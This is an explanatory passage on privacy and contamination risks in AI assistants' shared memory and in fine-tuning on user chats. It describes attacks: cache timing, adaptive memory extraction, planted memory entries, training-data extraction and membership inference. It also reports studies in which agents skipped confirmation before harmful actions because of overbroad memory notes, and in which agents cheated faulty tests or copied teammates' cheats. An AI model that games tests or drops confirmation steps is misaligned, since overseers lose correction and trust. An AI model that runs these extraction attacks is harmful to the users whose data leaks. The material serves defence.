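Even a well-protected memory can leak through a cache, a temporary store that lets a server reuse earlier work. Some systems save complete answers and return them when a later question is similar enough. tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026) explains that when customers share such a cache, one customer's saved answer, which may contain details from their data, can be returned to another customer who asks almost the same question. The access checks don't run, because the system doesn't search its memory again. The post recommends including the customer's identity in every cache key (the label used to find a saved item) and checking caches that software frameworks add without the developer's knowledge.

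A cache can also leak information without returning anyone's text. If users share the saved calculations that speed up prompts with the same beginning, an attacker can guess how another user's prompt begins, send that text, and time the response. An unusually fast response suggests that someone recently sent a prompt that begins the same way. The attacker can then extend the guess a little at a time.

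This works best for predictable text, such as a standard form with one unknown name. Variations in network speed make it harder. Giving each user a separate cache prevents it but loses much of the speed gain. Giving each organization a separate cache keeps more of that gain but doesn't protect colleagues from one another.

### Testing for leaks

A tester can plant a made-up secret in one account and try to retrieve it from others. *Who Remembers What?* placed private facts in ordinary-looking files that an agent might open while working, such as a half-finished loan application named "form.txt". It recorded whether the agent opened the file and whether the fact reached the material used to write memories, the user's own memory store, or another user's store. These records show where a leak began, which is hard to tell from the final answer alone.

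For the payroll assistant, a tester could plant an invented dispute in the employee's account, then use a colleague's account to ask about payroll errors, warehouse staffing and recent complaints. The tester should sometimes ask directly about the dispute and sometimes make ordinary requests that might bring it up by accident. The tester should inspect the retrieved entries as well as the answers, because a secret that reaches the prompt but not the answer may appear in an answer after a small change of wording or model.

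Testing with fixed questions underestimates what a determined attacker can learn. Lin and colleagues describe ADAM, an attack that uses each response to choose its next question. They also describe a way to test whether memory contains something the attacker already suspects. Confirming that an employee filed a complaint could be harmful even if the attacker learned nothing else.

Permissions change too, so Lin and colleagues propose comparing three versions of the same history, in which a person keeps access to a project, loses it, or loses and regains it. In the second version, the assistant should stop using restricted entries in that person's answers. In the third, it should resume using them when access returns instead of relying on its earlier refusal.

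Testers also need to measure whether a shared memory remains useful, since one that returns nothing never leaks. For each version of the system, they can plot the share of legitimate tasks completed against the share of planted secrets that another account extracts. An operator has no reason to choose a version that completes fewer tasks and leaks more than another. If one version is more useful and another leaks less, the operator has to decide how much usefulness to give up to reduce leaks.

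Some leakage brings no benefit. In one example from *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval*, the memory tool Mem0 returned 18 records for a question about a login service. Only one was relevant, and Mem0 missed the other relevant record. Returning fewer irrelevant records would give an attacker less to extract without making the answer worse.

A system that shows no leaks in a large test can still leak many times in use. If each request has probability p of leaking, the probability of seeing no leaks in n independent test requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest leak rate the test hasn't ruled out at that confidence level. For large n, this bound is about 3/n.

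| Independent probes with no leaks | 95% upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks per day at that rate, with a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | 3.7% | 37,000 |
| 450 | 0.66% | 6,600 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But an operator with only 3,000 clean probes as evidence can't rule out about 1,000 leaks a day.

The calculation also assumes that the probes are independent and resemble real requests. Three thousand rewordings of a few questions may all miss the same fault. If the probes fall into 100 groups whose members always succeed or fail together, the test has only 100 independent probes, and the upper bound rises to about 3%.

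When an access check is written in ordinary code, operators don't have to rely on probes alone. Lum and Zhang found no exposures in 450 trials with private entries, which by itself would support only the 0.66% upper bound in the table. But their rule is a few conditions that an engineer can read, and it always gives the same result for the same labels. The engineer can then look for ways around it. An instruction to a model can't be verified this way, so an operator relying on one would need about three million probes without a leak to support a limit of one leak a day.

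## Keeping one user's conventions and mistakes away from others

A user may have permission to read a memory entry that is wrong for them. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. One user asks an assistant to count patients "last year". The assistant takes this to mean the calendar year and correctly answers 0. Another user asks the same question, explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, and correctly gets 2. The assistant stores that exchange, and when a third user asks the original question, it applies the second user's definition without saying so and wrongly answers 2.

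### Testing the same request with and without the entry

Yang and colleagues measured this cross-user contamination by running each request with and without another user's exchange in the shared memory. They used only requests that the assistant got right without the exchange, and repeated each comparison three times. The contamination rate is the share of runs in which the added exchange changed the result.

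The researchers tested two assistants. The first, EHRAgent, answers questions about medical records by writing code, and its memory holds past questions with the code that answered them. They ran EHRAgent on two clinical datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU. The second works in a simulated Slack workspace and has access to the full history of everyone's conversations with it.

The researchers wrote 34 conventions that made sense for one user but could mislead another. They fall into three types:

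- A convention about meaning changes how the assistant understands a term. One user wants microbiology cultures counted as lab tests, and the next user's list of the most common lab tests includes them too.
- A convention about data handling changes how the assistant processes or reports a result. One user wants hospital visits reported as "zero" or "nonzero" for a dashboard. The next user asks how many visits a patient made and gets "nonzero" instead of 1.
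- A convention about procedure changes how the assistant does the work. One Slack user agrees to leave out messages that contain links, because they are usually automated. The assistant then leaves them out when another user asks for a ranking by total messages.

The contamination rate was 59.6% on MIMIC-III, 70.7% on eICU and 57.4% in the Slack workspace. On eICU, 98% of the failures were wrong answers that looked normal. On MIMIC-III, the assistant gave no answer at all in 41% of the failures, so the user could at least see that something went wrong.

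### Cleaning entries before storage

Yang and colleagues then added write-time sanitization, in which a language model rewrites each exchange before it enters the shared memory. The model keeps the basic task, the facts and the useful steps, and removes local definitions, formats and working methods. If it can't separate the two, the system stores nothing. The table shows contamination rates before and after this change.

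| Type of convention | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% | 83% → 0% |
| Data handling | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% | 20% → 7% |
| Procedure | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% | 67% → 7% |
| All | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% | 57% → 6% |

Sanitization worked well on Slack because the shared memory there contained only conversation. Once the sanitizer had removed a convention from the text, the assistant had nothing left to copy. EHRAgent's memory also contained code, which the sanitizer left unchanged and the assistant reused as a template.

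In one case, a user asked how much a patient's respiration had changed between the first and last measurements, and wanted only the size of the change. The assistant mistakenly wrote code that subtracted the lowest value from the highest instead of comparing the first and last. The sanitizer removed the user's request for an absolute value, so the entry looked clean, but the code remained. A later user who asked for the signed change got 26 instead of −1, because the code still contained both the first user's preference and the assistant's mistake.

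The assistant probably copied more code on MIMIC-III because questions about that database are harder to answer from scratch. It has 17 tables, and a typical question needs two or three. Conventions about procedure were the hardest to remove on both clinical datasets because they can shape the whole program. For example, a different way of counting patients may affect every step, whereas an engineer can undo rounding by deleting one line.

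Yang and colleagues suggest having the assistant write new code from the cleaned question instead of reusing the old code. The same would apply to the payroll assistant if it saved a script for filling in the form, because cleaning the sentence that describes the fix wouldn't change what the script does at another company.

### How far these rates apply

These rates don't measure how often contamination happens in real products. The researchers designed the conventions to cause errors and paired each one with up to three related requests. EHRAgent's memory held only five entries, and the assistant retrieved four of them for each request, so it nearly always saw the misleading one. In a store with thousands of entries, most requests would not retrieve it. But users asking a similar question would be the most likely to receive it, and they are also the ones it can mislead.

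Every test used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in newer models. In one experiment, a user told an agent during a routine chore, such as deleting an old file, that it didn't need to keep asking for confirmation. The agent wrote a note about this, and the researchers loaded the note into a new session with a high-stakes task.

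Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 almost never took a harmful action without checking first. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. A model compared 599 of these notes with what the user had said and judged 93% of them broader than the instruction. For example, "no need to check with me" during a clean-up could become a standing rule never to ask for confirmation.

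Liang and colleagues designed the tasks to reveal harm, and each memory came from a single simulated user, so their results don't measure rates of harm across users. But they suggest that a better model won't necessarily solve the problem. Shared memories tend to store short notes, and in these tasks notes usually did more harm than the full transcript of the same conversation, perhaps because the transcript shows what the user was talking about.

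### The claim about eight commercial products

The range of 57% to 71% also appears in claims about commercial products. Hughes, in *57-71% of AI Agents Leak Data Between Users. Here's the Fix*, attributes it to a survey by Mem0, a company that makes memory software, and says the survey measured contamination in eight products, including Claude Code, Copilot and Devin. Another post, *57-71% of AI agents leak data between users. Here's what to do*, dates the survey to June 2026.

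This almost certainly misreports the result from Yang and colleagues, whose April abstract gave the same range. They tested none of the eight products. *Memory Mechanisms in Agent Harness*, from AI Architecture Hub, appears to summarize the same survey. It describes how each product stores memories but mentions no contamination test, and it gives the range without a source. Claude Code, Codex and Windsurf keep their automatic memories in files on the developer's own computer, where other people's sessions wouldn't normally search.

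The headline also changes the meaning of the number. Yang and colleagues measured the share of test runs that another user's convention affected, but Hughes presents the number as the share of agents that leak data.

### Planting entries on purpose

Someone who wants to cause harm can use the same route. Lin and colleagues describe research from 2025 in which a user with no special access planted harmful records in a shared memory just by sending requests. The assistant could later retrieve those records for other people. An attacker may not need an account, because an agent can also save something it reads on a web page. People can also manipulate the ratings used in training, but ratings don't leave an entry that an investigator can read.

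These attacks are hard to spot because the harm may come weeks after the entry was written. A filter that examines one conversation at a time finds either a harmless-looking note or an assistant following its memory. The system's notes can also state a claim more confidently than the user did, as sometimes happened in a study cited by Lin and colleagues. When the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

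AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* advises developers to divide memory by user, team or another suitable boundary, so that a planted entry affects only one part. It also recommends keeping a history of changes that nobody can secretly alter. If memory is divided by team, a planted entry can still mislead the rest of that team, but not the rest of the company.

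Only people with permission to change a repository can cause Copilot to store facts about it. GitHub also tested the system by planting false entries that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that agents found the contradictions and corrected the entries in every test case, but doesn't say how many cases there were. The test was fairly easy because agents could check the entries against the code. An agent couldn't use a payroll database to check what a particular user means by "last year".

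### Cheating that spreads among agents

A shared record can also spread bad methods that nobody planted. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. They could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. Their instructions prohibited cheating, such as writing code that recognized the test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

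Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents who had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. In the first round, when the record was still empty and there was nothing to copy, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

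Marking cheats as rejected didn't reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated too. The agents could still see in the record a method that passed the test. An operator should probably remove rejected work from a shared memory instead of just labeling it, although Vaid didn't test whether this stops the spread.

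Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when the record showed that it had.

The experiments show a risk for assistants that serve many people from a common record of past work, since an agent helping one person could copy a shortcut from a session with someone else. They don't show how often this would happen. They also involved no human participants, so they don't show that people would cheat after seeing others do it.

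That risk depends on the model and on what the record contains. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the experiment closest to persistent memory, a new agent received only notes from an earlier agent. If the earlier agent had seen an accepted cheat, 39% of new agents cheated on a different problem, compared with 32% if it had not.

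Liang and colleagues found a much larger effect with notes from legitimate work. Their agents spent ten sessions correcting outdated tests and keeping notes on how to do it. On other problems with faulty tests, these notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, mostly because the model changed the tests. Claude Fable 5's rate went from 18% to 19%. A procedure such as "when a test disagrees with the code, update the test" can be right in ten sessions and still be dangerous as a general rule.

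### Labeling where an entry applies

One remedy is to record an entry's scope, meaning the situations in which it is valid. Let S be the situations that the original conversation supports and N the situations that the note covers. The note is too broad unless

N ⊆ S

The payroll tip meets this condition once it includes the company and the form's version. A definition such as "last year means the past 12 months" might be labeled with a single report or a single user.

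Agents may ignore even clear labels. In the experiments on skipping confirmation, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without checking in 10% to 60% of runs, even with full transcripts that kept all the original context. As with access checks, it is safer to have an ordinary program compare the label with the recipient's situation before the model sees the entry. *CAVE-Mem* (2026) proposes a similar check for agents that search their memory. It attaches explicit conditions to each experience for when it applies and when it doesn't, and lets the agent proceed without any experience if none fits.

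Separate stores can help keep one user's conventions and mistakes away from others. The system in *Who Remembers What?* stores general lessons separately from those specific to one user, one agent, or one user's work with a particular agent. When the researchers removed the store for individual users, the system retained 81% of preferences instead of 90%, even though the other stores could still record them. Sorting entries by scope can therefore help the user who contributed them as well as protect other people.

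But labels that are too narrow waste useful experience. Limiting the payroll fix to the employee's department, for example, would keep it from colleagues elsewhere who use the same form. *Memory Transfer Learning* found that coding agents did better on average as their pool of memories grew and covered more kinds of work.

### Requiring independent confirmation

An operator can also wait until several people confirm an entry before sharing it widely. Suppose 10% of users mean the past 12 months when they say "last year". If the assistant learns the definition from one user, it has a 10% chance of picking up this minority meaning. The chance that three users chosen at random all use it is 0.1%.

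Requiring several users to confirm an entry before sharing it works only if the confirmations are independent. Three people on the same finance team may share a convention because their manager chose it, so their agreement is little evidence that anyone else uses it. Someone who repeats a definition they got from the assistant adds no evidence, and an attacker could use several accounts to confirm a false entry. The system should look for confirmations from different teams and ignore those from anyone who had already received the entry.

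A contributor's approval is weaker evidence than it looks. In *After the Fix*, Zhang and Lin (2026) tested whether a memory becomes more useful once an agent has corrected a failed task and had its work accepted. On insurance and consulting workflows, agents completed 67% of new tasks with the full history of a corrected attempt, 42% with no memory, and 23% with the history of the failed attempt. Many of the corrections included steps that still applied to the new tasks, such as opening a ticket before acting and closing it afterwards.

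On a set of banking, law and consulting tasks, the corrected histories brought no clear improvement. In one case, a memory accurately recorded that the user had approved discounting a company's final value over six full years, but that approval applied only to an earlier request. The next request was explicitly for mid-year discounting, which would have used 5.5 years. The agent calculated both versions and chose the six-year one. It failed this task with every form of the corrected memory, but succeeded with no memory and with every version of the uncorrected one.

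### Letting entries expire

Expiry dates limit how long a mistake can last, especially when a form or policy changes. Ideally, an entry should expire when something it depends on changes. For example, the payroll fix should expire when the company releases a new version of the form.

Deleting unused entries is easier to automate, but it can remove correct entries and keep wrong ones. GitHub says Copilot can restart an entry's 28-day limit each time it validates and uses the entry. This is reasonable when the agent can check entries against code. Without such a check, a wrong but frequently used definition of "last year" would never expire, while a correct procedure needed once a year would be deleted after 28 days.

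An expired entry may also have shaped other entries. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which agents repeatedly turned past work into new skills. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, while removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it. Each entry should therefore record which earlier entries contributed to it, so that when one expires, the system can recheck the entries derived from it.

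### Telling the recipient about an inherited rule

The assistant can also tell a user when it has applied another user's rule. The third user in the opening example could have seen "2 patients, counting the past 12 months. This definition comes from an earlier request by another user." They could then have asked for the calendar year instead. The notice doesn't need to name the other user, and naming them could reveal what a colleague has been working on.

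A program should generate the notice from its record of the entries it retrieved, since the model may get the source wrong. Notifying the model doesn't replace telling the recipient. When Vaid added a line telling agents that the shared record was for information only, the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated fell only from 86% to 80%.

None of these studies tested whether people would read such notices, and users will learn to ignore them if they appear under every answer. The assistant could use the paired test to limit them, running a request with and without the inherited entry and showing a notice only if the answers differ. This roughly doubles the computation for a request, so an operator might reserve it for answers where an unnoticed error would have serious consequences, such as patient counts or pay corrections.

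## Training a common model on many users' conversations

An operator can test a stored entry by answering a request with and without it, but can't test a conversation this way after training the model on it, because there is no separate entry to leave out. The payroll fix, one user's meaning of "last year" and the manager's name may all have changed the same weights, which the model uses to answer every user.

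### How a conversation changes the weights

Fine-tuning measures how wrong each of the model's predictions was. The error on a token is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The error is 0.7 if p was 50% and 4.6 if p was 1%. The training program then changes all the weights slightly to reduce the average error over a batch of conversations:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

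The gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, each giving how fast the average error rises as that weight increases. Surprising tokens affect the weights more than predictable ones. In "eleven weeks of overtime", "eleven" has more effect than "of", which the model could have guessed.

The operator also chooses which tokens to train on. It can train the model to produce only the assistant's replies, with the user's messages as context. The model is then not trained to write the user's sentences, although the replies may repeat facts from them.

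Imitating old replies can make a good model worse. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on replies from real conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answer quality, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Some of the replies came from models weaker than Qwen3-4B, and users expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

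### Learning from the user's next message

Kleine Buening and colleagues get better results by learning from what the user wrote next. Their method, SDPO, is a form of self-distillation, in which a model with extra information teaches the same model without it:

1. The model calculates the probability of each token in the original reply.
2. It calculates the probabilities again with the user's follow-up message added to the prompt.
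3. Training makes a token more likely if its probability rose and less likely if it fell.

signal for a token = log(probability with the follow-up ÷ probability without it)

The model can learn from a user's follow-up without anyone rating the reply or writing a better one. Suppose the assistant begins its payroll answer with "Certainly!" and the employee replies, "Just the steps, please." If the follow-up lowers the probability of "Certainly" from 40% to 5%, the signal is −2.1, and the model learns to avoid the word. If the follow-up raises the probability of "void" from 20% to 50%, the signal is +0.9. When the follow-up is unrelated to the reply, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing.

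The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 real conversations with some 50,000 follow-up messages. They used a curated set with many corrections and complaints, and then a random set of the same size.

| Test | Before | After curated conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, answer quality | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
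| ArenaHard, math and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge and reasoning | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and most shrink or disappear when the model is trained on random conversations instead of curated ones. Curation kept only about 3% of the original logs, but this matters little to an operator with millions of chats.

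SDPO can also learn one person's preferences quickly. After it trained a model on 50 interactions with a simulated user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly answers, a model judge preferred the trained model's answers more than 85% of the time. This is useful in a personal model, but it brings back the contamination problem in a common one. In one example, a user asked for a more formal version of an email, and the training signal penalized words such as "Hey" and "Quick". If many users at law firms make such requests, the assistant may start writing stiff emails for everyone else.

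### Separating corrections from preferences

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to limit each change to the situations it suits. Their system, SLIFT, has a model split a follow-up message into separate points and compare each one with the original request.

Suppose the employee asks how to correct the form, then replies, "You forgot to void the old line. Use bullet points. And when is payday?" The correction about the old line is a fix, because every correct answer needs it. The request for bullet points is a refinement, because an answer could be correct without them. The question about payday is a new request, so SLIFT learns nothing from it.

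In 15,000 real cases of feedback, Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the points as fixes, 43% as refinements and 38% as offering nothing reliable to learn. If these classifications are roughly right, an operator who trains a model on whole messages is using mostly material that shouldn't change its default behavior.

SLIFT keeps the original weights fixed and trains two LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. One adapter, the Generalist, learns the fixes through a version of SDPO and writes a draft. The other, the Specialist, reads the request and the draft, then either leaves the draft unchanged or suggests a refinement for the Generalist to add. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B after training on the real feedback.

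| Test | Before | SDPO | Generalist only | Full SLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.6 | 79.8 | 84.4 | 86.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 44.5 | 41.8 | 47.0 | 47.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.3 | 60.5 | 62.2 | 62.2 |
| Preferred to the original logged reply | 77.4 | 75.7 | 77.5 | 78.8 |

In Li and colleagues' comparison, SDPO made the model worse on every test, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had reported gains with the same model. Li and colleagues used a different sample of conversations and trained only an adapter, and either could explain the difference. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than a rival's. It is not yet clear whether learning from whole follow-up messages reliably helps.

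Part of SLIFT's advantage comes from learning when to leave an answer unchanged. Training the Specialist only on examples that needed a change lowered the IFEval score from 86.4 to 72.2, probably because it kept revising answers that already followed the instructions.

Simulated users make this kind of learning look easier than it is. A model that judged both sets of training data rated 97% of the simulated users' first feedback as relevant, specific and usable, compared with 50% of the real users'.

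SLIFT also limits changes by task, without identifying the user. The Specialist may learn that payroll questions usually call for bullet points, but it can't detect that a particular recipient uses a screen reader and hates them. A preference like that still belongs in the recipient's private memory.

### Writing down lessons before training

In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a model reads transcripts of past sessions and writes general lessons from them. A copy of the model being trained receives these lessons in its prompt and acts as the teacher. The original's weights are then updated so that it matches the teacher's token probabilities without seeing the lessons. The operator releases the new version, collects more sessions and repeats the process.

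The researchers tested this on two text games whose rules the models had to discover. In one of them, Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target. Qwen3-4B solved 7.5% of the puzzles before training and 21.4% after training with a teacher that had written lessons in its prompt. When the teacher had raw transcripts instead, training raised the rate only to 7.8%.

In the game Frozen Lake, the player must cross a small grid without falling into a hole. The score of a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, rose from 7.3% to 31.1% with lessons from its own games, but only to 22.7% with lessons from a larger model's games. An operator that switches models may therefore have to collect some experience again with the new model.

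Before training begins, the operator could inspect the written lessons and remove the manager's name or a rule that applies to only one company. But Online Experiential Learning also uses transcripts as prompts while it trains the model, so the operator would have to remove such details from those too.

No human users took part, and a game's rules are the same for every player. The results therefore support pooling when everyone needs the same answer, but they do not show what happens when users want different things.

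### What a model memorizes

A model can produce a sentence from a training conversation without having memorized it. Many models could complete "void the old line and re-enter the…" from general knowledge. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) gives a definition that deals with this, known as counterfactual memorization:

memorization of a text = average performance on it when training included it − average performance on it when training did not

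Measuring memorization directly requires training many models, so auditors usually rely on tests that need less computation. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) cites earlier research that found that memorization increases with the size of the model, the number of times a text appears in the training data and the amount of context in the prompt. A model trained on users' chats is therefore more likely to memorize a complaint that an employee pastes into ten chats than one the employee mentions once.

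In an extraction test, the auditor gives the model the beginning of a training text and checks whether it produces the rest. The auditor also needs to run the test on texts that were not in the training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) demonstrates this with a deliberately flawed test, which asked the OLMo 2 model to repeat 3,000 training texts and 3,000 texts it had not been trained on. The model succeeded equally often on both sets, so its perfect copies were not evidence of memorization.

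Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, tested models trained on conversations about bookings. These models turn each conversation into a short record of details such as a restaurant, a time and a phone number. The researchers attacked the models by having them generate many such records without a real conversation, then picking out the ones most likely to come from the training data.

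Among the top guesses, up to 67% of individual details and 26% of complete records were real. When the attackers already knew part of a record, the best results rose to 100% for details and over 70% for complete records. These figures are the share of selected guesses that were right, not the share of the data recovered. The attack needed the model's token probabilities, which some products hide.

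The attackers extracted records that summarized users' messages, and these records contained private information. They couldn't extract the messages themselves, because training had used those only as context. An operator that trains only on the assistant's replies may have the same problem, since a reply such as "Your eleven missing weeks are worth £4,200" contains private details.

A chatbot that declines to recite its training data may still have memorized it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles. The model had memorized the articles during its earlier training, and the fine-tuning only made them extractable. Teaching a model to refuse therefore protects private text much less reliably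 than keeping that text out of the training data.

### Testing whether a text was used

A membership test estimates whether a particular text was in the training data. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) examines the tokens that the fine-tuned model still predicts wrongly. Suppose the employee wrote "eleven weeks of overtime" and the model predicts "two" instead of "eleven". If fine-tuning raised the probability of "eleven" from 0.1% to 2%, that sentence may have been in the training data. The test divides the total of all such increases in a text by the total of the decreases. A high ratio suggests that the text was in the data.

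The researchers fine-tuned three models on short news texts. The table shows the share of training texts that the test detected when it wrongly flagged 1% of other texts.

| Model | All weights trained | Only a LoRA adapter trained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

Training only an adapter helped a great deal, but less with larger models, and the researchers tried only one adapter setting. Stopping training early is not a complete solution either, because a separate test on GPT-2-XL detected 54% of the training texts after one pass through the data.

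Even a sensitive test can produce mostly false alarms when few of the tested texts were in the training data. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 messages, of which the operator trained on 100. At the GPT-2 detection rate of 82.6%, the test would correctly flag about 83 of those 100 messages and wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900.

The test also needs token probabilities and a copy of the model from before fine-tuning. The method in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) needs only the text the model generates. It has the model continue the first part of a document many times and measures how closely the continuations match the real ending. The method was less effective on newer models such as GPT-4o than on older ones.

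Membership tests often fail on models trained on huge amounts of web text, because each document has little effect on the model. One person's chat among millions is probably just as hard to detect in a large vendor's model. A company that retrains all the weights of a small model on a few thousand employees' chats faces a risk much closer to that in the middle column of the table.

### Testing whether a person was included

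Someone may want to know whether an operator trained on any of a person's conversations, without having the exact texts. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) distinguishes this from testing a single text and notes that it usually requires several samples of the person's writing. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, calculated a score from such samples:

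score = average of log(probability under the fine-tuned model ÷ probability under the original model)

If the fine-tuned model assigns a much higher probability to the person's new writing than the original model did, it was probably trained on that person's other writing. Revealing this could itself be harmful. For example, if a company trained a model only on conversations about harassment complaints, a positive result would reveal that the person had made one.

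The researchers measured how often the score ranked a randomly chosen person from the training data above a randomly chosen outsider. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The score was right 88% of the time on emails from the energy company Enron, 66% on news articles (counting each website as a person) and 56% on Reddit comments. Enron's data came from only 136 people, so each contributed a larger share, and emails contain names and signatures. Adding the same ten-token phrase to all of a Reddit user's comments raised the Reddit result to 65%.

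These were small models from 2021, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants, but the remedies are still useful. Removing repeated articles lowered the news result from 66% to 59%. For artificial users whose documents shared a distinctive phrase, cutting each user's contribution from 100 documents to 5 lowered the result from 77% to almost chance. A cap like this works only if the operator has enough users to manage with less data from each.

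### The Iruda chatbot

The best-known case of a chatbot disclosing private conversations comes from South Korea. In December 2020, the start-up Scatter Lab released Iruda, a chatbot with the personality of a 20-year-old student. The company had built it from messages people had uploaded to its other apps, including Science of Love, which analyzed their chats with a partner for signs of affection. Users soon reported that Iruda was giving out what looked like real people's names and addresses. It also made hateful remarks about minorities, and Scatter Lab suspended it in January 2021.

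South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that Scatter Lab had used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. The apps' privacy terms had mentioned "new service development", but the regulator decided that this wasn't consent, because people using the apps to analyze their relationships couldn't have expected their messages to be used for a chatbot. The company had also collected data from children under 14 without their parents' permission. In April 2021 the regulator imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, about $93,000 at the time.

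Iruda chose its replies from a database of roughly 100 million real sentences written by women in their twenties. Many of the disclosures were therefore probably direct copies from that database and had little to do with memorization in the model's weights. The company had also trained the model on the same conversations, so it needed to clean both the model and the database. Half of the people in those chats had never used the app, because only one participant had to upload each conversation.

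### Limiting one person's effect with differential privacy

Differential privacy compares two imaginary training runs, one with the employee's data and one without it. For any possible set of outputs,

P(output with the user's data) ≤ e^ε · P(output without it) + δ

The same must hold with the two runs swapped. If ε and δ were both 0, the two runs would be indistinguishable, and the model would learn nothing from anyone. At ε = 0.5, the employee's data can multiply the probability of any output by at most 1.65, apart from the small allowance δ.

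The allowance δ must be much smaller than one divided by the number of users, as *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Otherwise, a system could publish one randomly chosen user's entire history and still satisfy the definition of differential privacy.

The definition also limits how well the tests described above can work. If a test wrongly flags 1% of outsiders, then at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0 it can correctly flag at most 1.65% of the people in the data. This limit holds for every possible test, including future ones.

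The usual way to provide this guarantee is to change the training step:

1. **Calculate.** The program works out the weight change that each user's conversations would cause.
2. **Clip.** If a user's change is larger than a fixed limit, the program shrinks it to the limit. With a limit of 1, it would divide a change of size 4 by four.
3. **Add noise.** It adds up the clipped changes, then adds random numbers large enough to hide any one user's contribution.
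4. **Average.** It divides the result by the number of users and updates the weights.

Large operators can protect privacy with less noise because they average over more users. The amount of noise added depends on the limit on each user's contribution, so averaging over 10,000 users leaves a hundredth as much noise as averaging over 100. Each training step uses up some of the privacy budget, so the operator has to keep a running total. According to *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026), nothing done with the weights after training can weaken the privacy guarantee.

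Clipping doesn't work without the noise. Kandpal and colleagues tried it alone, and their test identified users just as well as before.

### Why the limit must cover a person

Like Google's Urania, many systems limit the effect of each message or conversation instead of each user. This is easier, but the protection weakens with every message someone sends. With δ = 0, the values of ε add up:

| Messages from one user | ε per message | ε for the user | Maximum factor, e^ε |
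|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 10 | about 22,000 |

A limit of 22,000 rules out almost nothing. This is the worst case, so the actual leak may be far smaller, but the user would have to trust that it is.

Kandpal and colleagues tested differential privacy for individual messages on the Enron emails. With ε = 2 per email, their score still ranked a person in the training data above an outsider 65% of the time, down from 88% without the protection. For the half of people with at least 279 emails, the combined ε was at least 558.

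Protecting each user still doesn't protect a third party whom many users discuss. If forty employees complain about the same manager, removing one employee's conversations changines little, because the model can still learn the manager's name from the other 39. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) avoided this difficulty in its Enron tests by leaving out received and forwarded emails, since messages with several authors need more complex protection. Leaving out such messages would be harder for an assistant that handles pasted emails and group chats.

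### The cost in quality

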